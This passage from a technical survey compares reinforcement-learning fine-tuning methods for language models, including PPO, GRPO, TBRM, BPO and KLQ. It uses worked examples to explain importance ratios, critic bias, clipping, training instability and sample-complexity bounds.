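The only difference is the importance ratio. Suppose the sampler is the station reference model, $\eta = 1$, and training has already moved the policy to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5):

| Response | $\mu$ | $\pi_\theta$ | Residual $e_\theta$ | Ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ | Regression: $\mu\,e_\theta$ | Return: $\pi_\theta\,e_\theta$ |
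|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunno | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| Turn around | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Turn left | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.056 | 2.5 | −0.011 | −0.028 |

A positive residual means the response is too likely, and a negative one means it isn't likely enough. Both methods have the same residuals, which show that "Dunno" is still slightly too likely. But the regression weights "Dunno" most heavily, since it makes up half the data, while the return gradient weights "Turn left" most heavily, since it makes up half of what the policy now generates.

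When $\pi_\theta = \mu$, every ratio is 1 and the two gradients are equal. The identity also holds if the penalty keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $\mu$, since $\mu$ then only supplies the data. The gradients of value fitting with the right $V^*$ and explicit maximisation of $J$ therefore differ by the same ratio.

The constant $c$ matters more to the regression than to the return gradient. Adding any number to $c$ leaves the return gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. It generally doesn't average to zero over the sampler's responses, so an error in $c$ biases the regression as soon as the policy has moved away from the sampler. This affects two preference-based methods that Zhang places in the same framework: SPPO, which uses a response's win rate as the signal and sets the normaliser to one half, and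 GPO, which uses a preference score and sets the normaliser to zero. Those choices are harmless on fresh data but can bias later updates.

KLPO instead fits the constant along with the policy. The best constant for the current policy is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. For token advantages, the first term is zero, leaving the same kind of KL term as in BPO. Zhang also shows how to compute the exact token-level gradient from final rewards, with one response per prompt and no critic, but leaves large-scale tests to future work.

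### Several updates on one batch

After the first gradient step on a batch, the policy no longer matches the one that sampled the data, so the two gradients differ. PPO then relies on its clipped importance ratio, whereas a regression keeps the sampling policy's weighting and needs no ratio. This difference matters for training on stale data, where ratios can become extreme.

The regression's updates also shrink as the policy approaches its target. In the example above, the residual for "Turn left" starts at $1.027 - 2 = -0.973$, shrinks to −0.056 when its probability reaches 0.5, and is zero at 0.529. A plain policy gradient loss with a stored advantage of 1.3 has no stopping point, which is why PPO clips. Linearising the residual, as BPO does, also removes the stopping point, so BPO needs a mask.

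This isn't strictly a difference between the two families, because an explicit objective with a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$ contains the same residual, so its updates also shrink near the target. The difference depends on whether the loss recomputes the log-ratio after each step. KLQ recomputes it through $Q_\theta$ while keeping its targets frozen, but after the first step its errors are still weighted by the old policy, and the gradient match no longer applies.

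### When the network can't reach the target

If the network can represent the ideal policy and the data include every response, fitting and explicit maximisation have the same solution. Otherwise they can prefer different policies, because they measure the distance to the target differently. Explicit maximisation minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}\right],$$

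while the regression minimises the squared log-ratio over the sampler's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log^2\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}\right]$$

For a small error on fresh data, the KL is about half the squared log-ratio, so it hardly matters which one is minimised. For large errors, the choice can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose the target is the station optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), and the network can represent only the unchanged reference model and a policy that almost never answers "Dunno".

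| Policy | KL to the target | Mean squared log-ratio | Penalised reward $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Few "Dunno" answers, (0.01, 0.31, 0.68) | 0.16 | 4.17 | 0.87 |

Explicit maximisation selects the second policy because it has a higher penalised reward, while the regression keeps the old policy. Half of the regression's data are "Dunno", and the second policy makes that response about 18 times less likely than the target does, which is a large error on a squared log scale. This error adds little to the KL because the second policy almost never writes "Dunno". Fitting the constant as well changes the regression's figures to 0.61 and 2.29, but not their order.

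If $J$ is what we want to optimise, the regression selects the wrong policy here. It keeps alternatives that could disappear under the KL, which would be useful if the reward for "Dunno" were too low by mistake. A large language model can represent far more than two policies, so the gap should be smaller in practice, but nobody has measured it in the work cited here.

The gap also depends on the data staying fixed. If developers resample after every gradient step, the policy part of each regression gradient is again the return gradient, and following it lowers the KL.

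### Token targets and response targets

Two methods can both fit an exponential step exactly and still end a round at different policies. REBEL's target multiplies the probability of a whole response by $e^{\eta r}$. BPO's target multiplies the probability of each token by $e^{\eta A}$, where the advantage assumes that the sampler will write the rest. From the station reference model with $\eta = 1$, these give:

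| Target | Dunno | Turn around | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Token by token | 0.198 | 0.285 | 0.517 |

The token-level step again raises "Turn" less, because it uses the sampler's average reward for what follows. In Zhang's analysis, the two targets agree only if the token normalisers have the same sum along every response. They don't in the station example, because "Dunno" involves one choice and the other responses involve two.

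Replacing the advantages with soft values fixes this. The soft value after "Turn" is calculated as if the next word will be chosen optimally, so the token-level factors multiply to exactly the response-level target. ShiQ and TBRM fit such soft values, relative to the reference model, whereas BPO and token-level KLPO use the sampler's ordinary values.

One exact token-level step therefore misses $\pi^*$ even with perfect estimates, although repeated steps with the reference penalty still converge to it.

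## What errors does each method make, and what makes training unstable?

Most of the comparisons so far assumed exact values and advantages. In a real run, both are estimated from a limited number of sampled responses, often using a network that is partly wrong. The resulting errors include noise, which averages out over many batches, and bias, which pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time.

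### How a critic's mistakes reach the policy

PPO and KLQ both put a learned state value into their targets, and λ sets how much they rely on it. Suppose the critic in the station example is right about the prompt (0.7) but predicts 1.0 after "Turn", where the correct value is 1.4. The true advantage of "Turn" is 0.7. Over many responses from the reference model, the estimates of it come out like this:

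| λ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The critic's error of −0.4 is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so a high λ removes most of the bias but lets in most of the noise. Setting λ = 0.95 protects less against the critic's errors in long responses than in two-word ones, because the estimate is a weighted average of the critic's predictions at later positions, and about half the weight falls on the next 14 tokens.

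If the critic's predictions are all off by the same amount, the error mostly cancels, because the advantage subtracts the prediction before a token from the predictions after it. Errors that depend on which token the policy chose distort the advantage. For example, if the critic undervalues a certain style of working, every token that leads into that style gets too low an advantage.

The usual justification for bootstrapping in PPO is that it reduces noise, though it introduces some bias. Brown and colleagues think their equivalence between KLQ and a modified PPO supports a more favourable view, in which bootstrapping also performs policy evaluation. Each round of fitting moves the critic's estimates towards the current policy's values, so the bias can shrink during training, provided the policy doesn't change faster than the critic learns.

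### Do language models need a critic?

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues, who advocated RLOO, argued that the main benefit of sampling several responses per prompt is eliminating the bias from bootstrapping, according to Brown and colleagues' summary. Ahmadian and colleagues' own results favoured λ = 1.

Brown and colleagues found a different result when they varied λ in KLQ. They trained it on summaries and chat replies, with reward models learned from human preferences, and λ = 0.95 was best or close to it. Larger values sometimes sped up learning near the start. The evidence is limited because the models had about a billion parameters, there were few repeats, and the curves are for KLQ only. The two results may also be compatible, since KLQ used one response per prompt, whereas RLOO uses several, which already reduces the noise that λ = 1 adds.

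Learning an accurate critic is harder for long mathematical reasoning, because the reward may arrive thousands of tokens after the step that earned it. VinePPO, from Kazemnejad and colleagues, assigns separate credit to different parts of a response without a learned critic. It returns to intermediate points in the response, which it can restore exactly because the state is only text. From each point, the policy completes the response several times, and VinePPO averages the rewards. The average is unbiased but takes a lot of compute to estimate precisely. With nine continuations from a point where the policy succeeds half the time, its standard error is still 0.17. VinePPO therefore supports finer credit assignment, but it is as much evidence against learned critics as for them.

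VC-PPO and VAPO correct errors in the critic. Yuan and colleagues describe VC-PPO as a response to two problems, a badly initialised value function and delayed rewards. It trains the critic before updating the policy, and it uses "decoupled GAE", with one λ for the critic's training targets and another for the policy's advantages. This lets the critic learn directly from the final reward while the policy update uses a less noisy estimate. VAPO adds some of these techniques to DAPO, a modified GRPO.

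In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a critic learned while they trained a four-billion-parameter model with PPO for 800 steps on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They used $\gamma=\lambda=1$, so the critic's target at every token was the final reward, and an ideal critic would predict the probability of eventual success. The critic's explained variance was −32 at first, which means that its errors varied 33 times as much as the outcomes did, and a constant guess would have been far better. By step 800, explained variance had reached about 0.55. This supports VC-PPO's choice to train the critic first, since a policy trained with the early critic at a low λ would have learned mostly from the critic's errors.

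AUC measures how well the critic ranks responses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking would score 0.5. On responses from an early policy, the critic scored 0.91 after 200 steps and 0.94 after 800. On responses from the later policy, it reached 0.96.

Much of that success comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, which GRPO's group average also does. When Li and colleagues compared only attempts at the same problem, the critic's AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842 over training, while ranking shorter attempts higher scored 0.583. When they cut responses off at 256 tokens, the critic's overall AUC was already 0.958, but its within-problem AUC was little better than chance. At 4,096 tokens, its within-problem AUC was 0.84. Early in a response, the critic therefore provides roughly the same information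 as a group average, and it adds more only once there is some reasoning to judge.

AUC measures only how well the critic ranks responses, but accurate advantages also require its values to be on the right scale. Across nine critic checkpoints, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect responses ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, so the critic's outputs were not reliable probabilities. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic also gave lower values to longer ones, with a correlation of −0.43. At λ = 1, neither fault biases the policy gradient, because the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0.95, a critic like this would push the policy away from tokens that lead to longer responses, even where length doesn't affect the answer.

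These results undermine the claim that critics can't learn anything useful from long responses. I would not read them as a win over critic-free training, since none of the runs that Li and colleagues list compares PPO with GRPO on the same verified rewards. The argument for dropping the critic is stronger in principle for short preference-trained responses, because less can go wrong between a token and its reward, but the λ experiment on such responses is mild evidence against dropping it.

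### One advantage for every token

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so sampling "Turn around" (+0.3) raises the probability of "around", even though it is the worse of the two second words.

This error is noise, not bias, so the policy learns the right thing with enough samples. After "Turn", the policy writes "around" 60% of the time with an advantage of +0.3 and "left" 40% of the time with an advantage of +1.3. The average advantage is 0.7. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, only the difference from that average affects them, which leaves the correct token advantages of −0.4 for "around" and +0.6 for "left".

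Critic-free methods avoid bootstrapping bias, but their updates are noisier, and they need more samples to average out the noise when responses are long. Suppose one step in a 1,000-token solution decides whether it succeeds. The other tokens receive the same push as that step, upwards in successful samples and downwards in failures, and these pushes cancel only over many responses.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

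GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does introduce bias, in the sense that the update no longer follows the average reward. Take rewards of 0 or 1 and write $p$ for the policy's success rate on a prompt. With very large groups, the expected update for the prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves a prompt. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time counts five times as much as one that it solves half the time. This effect is weaker in the small groups used in practice. With eight responses per group, the factor is only about 1.4, because 92% of the groups for the harder prompt contain no correct response and give no signal.

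With a learned reward model, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Four summaries with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If score differences of 0.01 are too small to be reliable, GRPO gives noise as much weight as real differences in quality. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the first group advantages a hundred times smaller than the second group's.

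GRPO's loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer. This favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Dr. GRPO corrects such distortions.

### What clipping leaves out

Clipping removes some tokens from the gradient, which biases the gradient estimate. It also limits how much rare tokens can gain from one batch more tightly than it limits common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 stops contributing once its probability reaches 0.012. If the token started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach, so its probability can grow to near certainty. This tends to make the policy less varied. DAPO addresses this with "clip-higher", which raises the upper limit without changing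 the lower one.

PPO and GRPO leave a second bias uncorrected because their ratio adjusts for the change in the current token's probability, but not in the probability of the text before it. If the sampler wrote "Turn" half the time and the updated policy would write it 80% of the time, the loss still weights the choice after "Turn" as if that choice came up in half of all responses. The bias is small when the two policies are close.

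### A small residual can hide a poor policy

The main danger in direct value fitting is that a network can fit the common responses in the data well but overestimate a rare one, which the resulting policy then favours. Suppose the stored data for the station prompt are 90% "Dunno", 9.9% "Turn around" and 0.1% "Turn left". With $\beta = 1$, a network fits the first two perfectly but overestimates the logit of "Turn left" by 3. Its mean squared residual is only $0.001\times 3^2 = 0.009$, but the resulting policy answers "Turn left" 96% of the time and has a penalised reward of 0.56, below the reference model's 0.70.

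The average residual under the data is 0.003, but under the new policy it is 2.87. Yuan and colleagues prove that the second kind of average is the one that matters. For a policy $\hat\pi$ that comes from a fitted value function, with residuals $e$ in TBRM's units,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\beta\max_{\pi\in\{\pi^*,\,\hat\pi\}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\Big|$$

The residual must be small on responses from the learned policy and from the optimal one. Training controls it only on responses from the sampler. In the response view, the link between them is

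$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\big)^2 \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

$C$ measures coverage and equals 1 when the two policies match. In the example it is about 917, so a squared residual of 0.009 is just large enough to allow the average of 2.87.

Yuan and colleagues show that in many-step problems, when one residual is squared for a whole trajectory, the penalty for poor data coverage adds up over steps rather than multiplying at every step, which had been a worry. Each term in the sum measures how well the data cover the states and actions at that step. This helps less for text than it appears to, because a state is the entire text so far, and covering the state and action at the last token already means covering the whole response.

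Fresh sampling helps correct overvaluation: if the network overvalues a response, the policy starts to generate it, and the next batch exposes the mistake. It corrects undervaluation less reliably, because the policy generates an undervalued response less often and may never sample it again. Explicit methods share this weakness, since they also learn only from sampled responses.

### When a tool adds random text

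Double sampling becomes a practical problem when a search engine or another program contributes to the response. Suppose a tool returns page A or page B with equal probability, and the policy then chooses between two answers. The answers have rewards of 2 and 0 after page A, and both have a reward of 0 after page B. The reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, and $\beta = 1$.

After page A, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.88. Minimising TBRM's loss gives 0.79, even with unlimited data that contain both answers equally often. The soft value is 1.43 after A and 0 after B, but TBRM has to fit both with a single prompt value. The fitted value is 0.60, which is too low for responses that go through A. Keeping the policy closer to the reference model can reduce the remaining residuals for those responses, so minimising the loss makes the policy learn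 less from them, even though page A came up by chance.

Yuan and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, so their proofs don't cover tools with random outputs. Policy gradients don't have this bias, because they need only the probabilities of the policy's own tokens and the rewards that followed, though the tool's randomness makes those rewards noisier. Frozen targets, as in KLQ, also avoid the bias. BPO's exact regression avoids it too, because its errors average to zero at each token, so the tool's randomness adds only a constant to the loss.

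### Estimating V* from a few responses

Some value-side methods replace $V^*$ with an estimate from several responses to the same prompt. They average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$. The average is unbiased, but taking its logarithm introduces a bias, which is large when $\beta$ is small.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, rewards are 0 or 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then

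$$V^* = 0.1\,\log\big(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{10}\big) \approx 0.77$$

Four responses contain no success 66% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 0. More responses help, slowly:

| Responses | Chance of no success | Average estimate of $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.63 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.73 |

The method uses these estimates in place of $V^*$ in $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - V^*$. After four failures, the right side is 0, so the method doesn't change the probability of those failures. With the correct value, it would make each one about 2,200 times less likely. If one of the four succeeds, the estimate is 0.86, which is slightly too high, and the target multiplies the probability of success by 4 instead of 10. The target success rate is then 40% instead of nearly 100%.

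Pairwise methods such as REBEL avoid this bias because they don't need $V^*$, although a pair with equal rewards gives them no information about success. BPO also avoids it, because it uses the sampler's ordinary average reward. TBRM learns each prompt's value with weights shared across all prompts. It therefore doesn't take the logarithm of an estimate from a tiny sample, but the learned value can lag far behind or generalise wrongly from other prompts.

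### How training breaks down

A bias of fixed size makes the final policy worse. Training becomes unstable when an error changes the policy or the targets in a way that produces a larger error in the next round.

Correcting exactly for a changed policy requires multiplying the token-level importance ratios over the whole response. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of their sum is $1000\times0.05^2 = 2.5$. If the sum is roughly normal, the weighted batch carries only $e^{-2.5}\approx 8\%$ as much information as an unweighted one. At 4,000 tokens it carries only 0.005% as much, and one response can dominate the update. PPO and GRPO use token-level ratios and accept their bias because these ratios stay moderate. Regressions without ratios avoid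 this growth in variance, but they don't correct for the changed policy either, so their data cover the new policy's responses poorly.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, is the usual warning sign of unstable training. When it collapses, the policy writes almost the same response every time. All the rewards in a GRPO group are then equal, so the group provides no training signal, and the policy never samples better alternatives. Li and colleagues saw entropy collapse in some early runs and drift upwards without settling in others. Those runs used between 2 and 16 updates on each batch of 256 to 1,024 responses.

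They then took a single gradient step per batch, using every response in it. Both failures lessened, and PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. They conclude that the update, not the critic, caused the instability. That fits the mechanisms above, since with one step on fresh data the ratios stay at 1 and clipping never acts. However, the change reduced both the number of steps per batch and the noise in each step, so it doesn't show which reduction mattered.

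Taking several steps per batch doesn't always cause trouble either. Brown and colleagues took four for both PPO and KLQ, and the two methods reached similar rewards. Their models' responses were short and they set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05, whereas Li and colleagues used no KL penalty. TBRM makes only one update per batch, so its smooth training can't be attributed to value fitting alone. Brown and colleagues found KLQ, if anything, "more robust than PPO" to changes in learning rate, though their curves were noisy.

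Noisy advantages do more harm when a method always takes a full-size step, as the hard KL limit does in the two-action problem of Lazić and colleagues. With noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate favours the worse action in at least 1.3% of updates if the true gap between the actions is 1, and in at least 13% if the gap is 0.5. After each such mistake, an update with a hard KL limit of 1 leaves the better action with a probability of at most 0.37. These mistakes continue throughout training, so the total lost reward grows in proportion to time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect because it scales a small gap up to full size.

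Value fitting has its own feedback loop because its targets are bootstrapped. The loop can get stuck, as in Yuan and colleagues' two-policy example, where a frozen value keeps a method at the uniform policy for ever. The targets can also keep growing. The soft value exponentiates the action values, so overestimates affect it more than underestimates do. If many next tokens are about equally likely and their values have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the soft value is too high by about $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is 0.05 when $\sigma = \beta = 0.1$. One-step Q-learning passes this excess back to the previous token, which adds its own, and after 20 such tokens the total equals a full reward of 1. The excess is much smaller in practice because language models usually give one next token most of the probability. TBRM avoids most of the build-up because its intermediate values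 cancel.

The same division by $\beta$ makes value-based policies sensitive to the choice of penalty. At TBRM's $\beta$ of 0.002, an error of 0.02 in a separate value network would change two tokens' relative odds by a factor of about 22,000. TBRM can run at that setting because it fits the logits directly and stops well short of the exact solution. For an explicit update, a small $\beta$ only weakens the pull towards the reference model.

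The reference model can itself be a source of instability if it is too sure of itself. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated walking and hand manipulation, where policies choose continuous movements from a normal distribution. The KL penalty then contains the term

$$\frac{(m_\pi - m_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2},$$

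where $m$ is each policy's average action. A difference of 1 in the averages costs 0.5 if $\sigma_{\text{ref}} = 1$ and 50 if $\sigma_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The gradient also grows as $1/\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2$. Reference networks trained to imitate experts turned out to be most certain in situations far from the demonstrations, which is exactly where their predictions were worst. A minimum variance stops the explosion but still pulls the policy towards bad actions. Rudner and colleagues instead used a reference whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and training became stable.

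The problem is milder for language models. Making a token 100 times less likely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ adds only $\log 100\approx4.6$ to its log-ratio. Still, if the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that the reference model gives $10^{-8}$, the log-ratio is 17.7. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.89, nearly as large as a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A residual loss squares the sum containing this log-ratio, so a few such tokens can dominate the loss for a batch.

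### When all states share the same weights

Even exact advantages don't guarantee progress when all states share one set of weights. If each state has its own action probabilities, the exponentially weighted update improves every state separately, whichever states turn out to be important. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) show in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* how this argument fails for a policy with shared weights, a problem they call contextual coupling.

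Suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls how often a model answers briefly on two kinds of prompt. Brief answers earn 1 and long ones 0 on the first kind, and the rewards are reversed on the second. If the training data contain both kinds equally, the two gradients cancel and the model stays at 50% brief answers, which earns an average reward of 0.5 on any mixture of prompts. If 90% of the prompts in use are of one kind, always giving the answer length rewarded on that kind would earn 0.9. The training data don't show which kind will be more common in use, even though they cover both kinds and every advantage is exact.

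Li, Zhang and Jiang prove a general version for learning from stored data. They consider any update that uses only statistics of the states in the data, which includes the natural extension of mirror descent to shared weights. For every such update, they construct two problems and show that the average shortfall never falls below a fixed amount on at least one of them, even with infinite data and a perfect critic. Good coverage doesn't help, because a gain in one state can hide a loss in another. The proof doesn't cover updates that reweight the data towards the states the current policy visits, but this reweighting brings back large importance ratios. Their remedy assumes that the policy's weights can reproduce the critic's preferences well enough. One of their two updates is a least-squares fit closely related to the natural policy gradient.

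A large network can usually tell two kinds of prompt apart, so its conflicts should be subtler than in this example. Developers also choose the training prompts, and with fresh sampling the later states come from the current policy. But the mixture of prompts still determines how any remaining conflicts are resolved. Because all prompts share the same parameters, GRPO can change which policy training ends at by counting hard prompts more. If each prompt had its own parameters, this reweighting would only change how fast each one improved.

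## How many samples does each need, and can it reuse old ones?

Training uses prompts, generated responses, and computing time. Each prompt needs some way to judge the answers, and both generation and updates take computing time. A method can use little of one resource but a lot of another.

Yuan and colleagues compared TBRM with GRPO and PPO, giving every method the same number of steps and 128 mathematics problems per step. Over 760 steps, TBRM with one response per problem generated about 97,000 responses, while GRPO with four generated about 389,000. GRPO's average accuracy was 0.80 points higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.27 points higher with a 7-billion one, but TBRM trained the larger model 3.1 times as fast. PPO also used one response per problem, but it took about 1.3 times as long per step as TBRM and used about 1.5 times as much memory, because it trains a critic.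 With four responses per problem, TBRM needed about the same resources as GRPO. TBRM therefore uses fewer resources because it has no critic and samples fewer responses, not because it fits values.

DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers, so no update is wasted. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about four times as many responses as GRPO.

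For mathematics, a program checks each answer at almost no cost. In RLHF, the expense is in collecting the comparisons used to train the reward model, which can then score any number of new responses without further labels.

### What exponential weights guarantee

The exponentially weighted update has a classical regret guarantee. Regret is the total reward that a method loses over $K$ rounds by using its own policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ instead of some better policy $\pi'$. In the response view, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no reference penalty, the loss in round $k$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A_k]$, the average advantage of the better policy's responses.

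To derive the bound, follow the divergence from $\pi'$ to the current policy. Substituting the update $\pi_{k+1} = \pi_k e^{\eta A_k}/Z_k$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_k) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A_k] + \log Z_k$$

Each round with a large loss therefore moves the policy a long way towards $\pi'$, apart from the $\log Z_k$ term. That term is small. The advantages average to zero under $\pi_k$ and lie in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\log Z_k \le \eta^2/8$. Now add up the rounds. The intermediate divergences cancel, and the last one can't be negative, so

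$$\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[A_k] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K}{8}$$

If $\pi_1$ is uniform over $|A|$ actions, the divergence is at most $\log|A|$. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8\log|A|/K}$ then bounds the regret by $\sqrt{K\log|A|/2}$. The bound on average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ and depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. For a single choice among 50,257 tokens, 542 rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1.

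A pretrained model is a much better starting point than a uniform policy. If the reference model writes the best response once in a million attempts, $\log 10^6\approx 13.8$ replaces $\log|A|$, and about 690 rounds are enough for a whole response. The token-level step has a weaker bound because the losses at each position add up. The bound for a response of $H$ tokens is $H\sqrt{K\log|A|/2}$, so a 1,000-token response would need a million times as many rounds as a single token.

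The bound counts rounds rather than responses, and it assumes that in every round the method receives the exact advantage of every possible action, including those the policy didn't try. If the method receives only the reward of the action it took and treats the actions as unrelated, the standard bound grows to order $\sqrt{K|A|\log|A|}$, and the 541 rounds become about 100 million. Noise that averages to zero does limited damage, but a critic that is consistently wrong by 0.05 on good responses can lower the expected reward by 0.05 in every round, however long training runs.

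In return, the bound holds even if the advantages change arbitrarily between rounds. Huang and colleagues' bound for exact steps shrinks faster, as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but it relies on a fixed reward.

### Paying the policy to explore

A critic's estimates are least reliable for responses that the policy rarely produces, and the best response may be one of them. Optimistic actor-critic methods add a larger bonus to more uncertain estimates, so an unfamiliar response gets a high estimate until the policy has tried it.

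Let $b_k(y)$ be the bonus, and suppose it is large enough that the optimistic reward $\hat r_k$ is never below the true one and never more than $2b_k$ above it. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi_k) \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[\hat r_k]\big) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[b_k]$$

The exponentially weighted update controls the bracket, by the argument above. The last term involves only responses that the current policy generates, and generating them reduces the uncertainty about them. The analysis therefore doesn't need to assume that the data already cover the best policy.

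If the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features of the response, ordinary regression gives the size of the bonus. With one response per round, the bonuses add up to order $d\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an average loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ responses, plus a smaller number for the exponential weights. In linear problems with many steps, a similar argument gives a bound with extra powers of the response length.

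In theory, the argument extends beyond linear models. A measure of how often models that fit the earlier data can still mispredict new data replaces the number of features, and this measure can be extremely large for neural networks. There is also no exact formula for a language model's uncertainty about a response, so a practical bonus would be a guess. In RLHF, the bonus conflicts with the KL penalty, because it pushes the policy towards text where the reward estimate is uncertain, and the penalty exists largely to keep the policy away from such text. PPO, GRPO, KLQ and TBRM have no such bonus and explore only through random sampling, so the optimistic guarantees don't apply to them.

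### TBRM's guarantee

TBRM's theorem makes the opposite assumption. It takes the data as given and asks how good a policy they can produce. Let $D$ be a set of responses drawn independently from a sampler $\mu$, $H$ the response length and $p$ the number of parameters. Suppose training gets within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the lowest achievable TBRM loss. Yuan and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

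$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \tilde O\left(\sqrt{H\,C\left(\beta^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{H^2\,p}{|D|}\right)}\right)$$

The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, bounded logits and a network that can represent the optimal action values exactly. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of responses grows as $H^3Cp/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient:

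$$C = 1 + \max_{\pi,\,h}\;\chi^2\big(d_h^\pi\,\|\,d_h^\mu\big), \qquad \chi^2(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{P}{Q}\right] - 1$$

Here $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of the state and token at position $h$ when $\pi$ generates the text. $C$ is 1 if every policy the network can represent generates text with the same distribution as the sampler, and it is large if some policy often produces states and tokens that the sampler rarely produces.

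The fear that TBRM's cost would multiply at every token comes from the obvious way to transfer a bound from the sampler's responses to another policy's, which weights each response by the product of its token ratios. The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, which Yuan and colleagues sharpen and prove more simply than its originators did, replaces the product with a sum:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le \Big(1+\sum_h \chi^2(d_h^\pi\|d_h^\mu)\Big)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

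Think of $f$ as the Bellman residual at one token. Let $\bar f(s)$ be the total residual that the sampler still expects to collect from state $s$, and define the surprise at each token as

$$m_h = f(s_h,a_h) + \bar f(s_{h+1}) - \bar f(s_h)$$

The total residual equals $\bar f(s_1)$ plus all the surprises. Under the sampler, each surprise averages to zero whatever came before it, so the cross terms average out when we square the total, and the mean square splits into one piece per token. We can then change each piece from an average under $\mu$ to one under $\pi$ separately, which loosens the bound by a factor that depends only on how well $\mu$ covers that position. Finally, we recombine the pieces using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

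Suppose every token is a choice between two options. $\mu$ picks them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and $\pi$ with 0.6 and 0.4. The factor for one token is $0.6^2/0.5 + 0.4^2/0.5 = 1.04$. Over 1,000 tokens, the product of these factors is about $10^{17}$. If the state records only the position, the lemma's factor is $1 + 1000\times0.04 = 41$.

But the lemma saves this much only when different histories lead to the same state, which never happens in text, so the term for the last position already contains the full $10^{17}$. For text, the lemma is never better than comparing whole responses directly, and no bound that allows an arbitrary $f$ can be. The lemma does show that squaring the summed residual doesn't cause the exponential factor.

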